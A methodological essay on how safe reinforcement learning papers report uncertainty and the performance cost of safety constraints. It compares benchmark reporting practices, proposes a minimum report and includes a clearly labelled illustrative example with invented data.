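In 2019, authors claimed to define their measures clearly in 87% of submissions, but marked error bars as not applicable in 36%. They claimed to describe how they ran their experiments in 89% of submissions, so at least a quarter of submissions must have included experiments and still had error bars marked as not applicable.

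The checklist answers were not always reliable either. About 40% of authors reported providing code at submission, but reviewers found the code for only 71.5% of those papers. Some reviewers may have overlooked a link, but a "yes" on the checklist is weak evidence by itself. Only 34% of reviewers found the answers useful for evaluating the paper.

Code sharing rose from under half of accepted papers in 2018 to 74% in 2019. The conference also introduced a code policy in 2019, so the checklist may not have caused the increase. Pineau and colleagues conclude that they have no firm evidence that the programme improved the papers. They also cite medical research showing that a checklist made reports of clinical trials more complete. More complete reports would help readers of safety papers even if the experiments stayed the same.

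### Current practice in safe reinforcement learning

The next table compares six sources. FSRL's *Benchmarks* is the results page of another software library for safe reinforcement learning. Tetteh and Fleming's row combines their two driving papers from 2026.

| Source | Training runs per method | Uncertainty shown | What it describes | Results over the cost limit | Data beyond the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
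| Ji and colleagues | About 3 | None in the main tables | | Printed in grey | Experimental data |
| OmniSafe | 5 | Standard deviation | Ten evaluations over several seeds | Same table, unmarked | Raw data and logs |
| FSRL | 3 | Not explained | Curves averaged over seeds | Separate curves for constraint cost | None mentioned |
| Tomilin and colleagues | 10 | 95% interval | Training runs | Plotted, but cannot count as a win | Code and environments |
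| Yun and colleagues | 10, with common seeds | 95% interval | Training runs | Included, with the worst run's safety rate | Means and standard deviations |
| Tetteh and Fleming | 2 to 10 | 95% interval for the difference | Training runs | Included, with counts of compliant runs | Rates for individual runs |

The last three sources treat the training run as the unit, but none of the six gives an interval for a performance cost. Tetteh and Fleming's intervals compare two versions of PPO-Lag, both of which have a safety mechanism. All eight methods in the main comparison by Yun and colleagues also have one, so a reader can't calculate a performance cost from that comparison.

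Readers can still work out some differences for themselves. Over ten runs on the lane-keeping task, SAC with a Lagrange multiplier strayed from its target path by 0.54 metres on average (standard deviation 0.18), and Yun and colleagues' own method by 0.53 (standard deviation 0.01). Yun and colleagues don't report the correlation between runs with the same seed, but whatever it is, the standard deviation of the paired difference must lie between 0.17 and 0.19. The 95% interval is therefore about ±0.13 metres around a difference of 0.01. The new method was safe in every episode and the Lagrangian one in only 30%, so the data support a large gain in safety with at most a small loss of accuracy.

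Yun and colleagues also make bad runs easy to spot by reporting two kinds of mean. The interquartile mean of CPO's error on this task was 2.51 metres, but the ordinary mean was 4.83, with a standard deviation of 6.25. The two means differ this much because a few agents did far worse than the rest.

### Checking one published claim

Ji and colleagues write that on the velocity tasks, PPO-Lag reduced the constraint cost by 98% compared with PPO, while reward fell by only 45%. Averaging over the six tasks in their table gives both numbers. The loss of return on individual tasks ranged from 28% on Humanoid Velocity to 56% on two others.

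The 98% reduction is less impressive than it sounds, because PPO's constraint cost averaged 30 times the limit, and an agent exactly at the limit on every task would have achieved a 97% reduction. PPO-Lag also exceeded the limit by 11% on Swimmer Velocity, which is not visible in the average. On Half-Cheetah Velocity, PPO-Lag had almost no constraint cost, so it may have given up more reward than the limit required.

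The 45% figure has no uncertainty interval, but OmniSafe reports standard deviations for the same six tasks, and its results give an average loss of 48%. If the standard deviations describe five independent runs per arm, the 95% interval is roughly 41% to 55%. This shows that a few runs are enough to establish a loss of this size, but it doesn't independently confirm the 45%, because the two benchmarks share developers.

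The choice of implementation adds uncertainty that such an interval leaves out. Ji and colleagues compared three implementations of CPO on Humanoid Velocity, all of which stayed within the limit. Their returns were 71%, 36% and 5% of PPO's, so the performance cost of CPO was 29%, 64% or 95%, depending on the implementation.

### A minimum report

A paper that claims a performance cost should include at least the following.

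| Item | What to report | Fault it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity and baseline | Units, point in training, and the program and settings in each arm | Crediting the safety mechanism with a difference in code |
| Limit and constraint cost | The limit, both arms' constraint costs, and an upper bound for the constrained arm | Calling an agent safe when it broke the limit, or using a limit that changes nothing |
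| Runs and pairing | Training runs per arm, what partners share, both standard deviations and the correlation | Counting episodes as runs, or claiming a benefit from pairing that did not occur |
| Tuning | Settings tried in each arm, and the seeds for tuning and for the final runs | Comparing with a weak baseline, or reporting a lucky winner |
| Interval | The 95% interval for the difference, and how it was computed | Reading "no significant difference" as "no loss" |
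| Results per task | The difference and constraint cost on every task | Hiding a large loss or a violation in an average |
| Failed runs | How many failed and why, with all of them in the main result | Making a method look better or safer by deleting its failures |
| Margin | The largest acceptable loss, and when the experimenter fixed it | Choosing a margin that the results already meet |
| Raw scores | Return and constraint cost for every run, with pair labels | Mistakes that nobody else can find |

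The raw scores are the most valuable item, because readers can recompute the interval, the correlation and the per-task results from them. They also take up little space, since two arms with ten runs on each of eight tasks need only 160 rows.

Publishing the scores and the code also means readers don't need to ask for them. Pineau and colleagues cite an attempt to reproduce 255 papers, which succeeded for 85% of those whose authors helped and for 4% of those whose authors didn't reply. Authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to help, so the gap probably overstates the effect of the help.

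### A vague claim made complete

Suppose a paper claims: "Our method is safer with comparable reward." The five matched pairs from the section on pairing could be the data behind it. With invented details for the rest of the experiment, a complete version would be:

> On level 1 of Point Goal, we compared PPO with the same program plus a Lagrange multiplier and a cost limit of 25. We trained five pairs of agents for 10 million steps. The two agents in each pair shared initial weights, layouts and evaluation episodes. We ran 30 tuning trials for each arm, using separate seeds. The multiplier lowered the mean final return from 21.6 to 19.8, a performance cost of 1.8 (95% paired t interval 0.8 to 2.8, standard deviations 4.5 and 5.1, correlation 0.99). This is below the margin of 3 we fixed before training. Mean constraint cost fell from 61 to 22, a reduction of 39 (95% interval 30 to 48). The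 one-sided 95% upper bound on the constrained agents' mean constraint cost is 25.2, so we have not shown that the method meets the limit. No run failed to learn, and we excluded none. The final returns without and with the multiplier were 20 and 18, 24 and 23, 15 and 12, 27 and 25, and 22 and 21. The constraint costs, in the same order, were 61 and 22, 74 and 27, 48 and 18, 66 and 20, and 56 and 23.

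"Comparable reward" hid a loss that is clear in the data, and "safer" hid that the method might not meet its limit. The vague claim would have fit the reordered version of the same returns equally well, even though that version is consistent with a loss of almost half. From the complete claim, the researchers can also see that they need more pairs to establish safety.

### The objection about computing time

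Repeated training can take a very long time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days on one graphics processor. But most items in the minimum report describe runs the researchers have already done. Only more runs and more tuning add much computing time, and researchers with three runs per arm can still publish their raw scores and an appropriately wide interval.

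The main single-agent table by Ji and colleagues covers nine methods on 26 tasks, which comes to 702 runs at three runs per method on each task. With about the same number of runs, researchers could instead compare PPO with one constrained version of it on eight tasks, using 43 runs per arm. That would detect a loss of 0.6 standard deviations on each task with 80% power, whereas three runs per arm would often miss a loss three times as large. A broad benchmark helps show which methods work on which tasks, but it is a poor way to measure how much any one of them reduces performance.

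Faster simulators help too. Tomilin and colleagues ran all their experiments in two weeks on one graphics processor, and estimate that equivalent experiments in Safety-Gymnasium would take nearly a year.

Ten runs may still be infeasible with a physical robot or a large language model. Patterson and colleagues distinguish between a demonstration, which shows what a system can do, and a scientific study, which tries to explain an algorithm's properties. One safe, capable agent is a good demonstration. Limited computing time is a fair reason to stop there, but it doesn't justify a general claim about how much the safety mechanism reduces performance.

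### Questions to ask of a published claim

These questions are in rough order of how likely each answer is to change the conclusion. The order is a judgement based on the cases described so far, because nobody has counted how often each answer does so.

1. Did both arms use the same program and get the same tuning? On Point Push in CRAX, retuning only the constrained agent turns a loss into a gain. If the baseline comes from another paper or library, even the sign of the result is in doubt.
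2. Did the constrained agent meet the limit, and did the unconstrained agent exceed it? PPO-Lag's loss on Point Goal in Safety-Gymnasium isn't the price of meeting the limit, because the agent exceeded it. If the unconstrained agent was already safe, the difference has little to do with safety.
3. How many agents did the researchers train, and does the number after the ± sign describe the variation between them? Extra evaluation episodes don't count as extra agents.
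4. What is the largest loss that the data allow? If a paper gives only a mean and standard deviation for each arm, the reader can compute an unpaired interval. A claim of "comparable reward" means little if that interval includes a loss of 40%.
5. Which runs, episodes, checkpoints or tasks are missing? Suspicious signs include the best score during training, a filter for outliers, and a different number of runs in each arm.
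6. Would a stricter limit give a different answer? A small loss at one limit may only mean that the limit was easy to meet.
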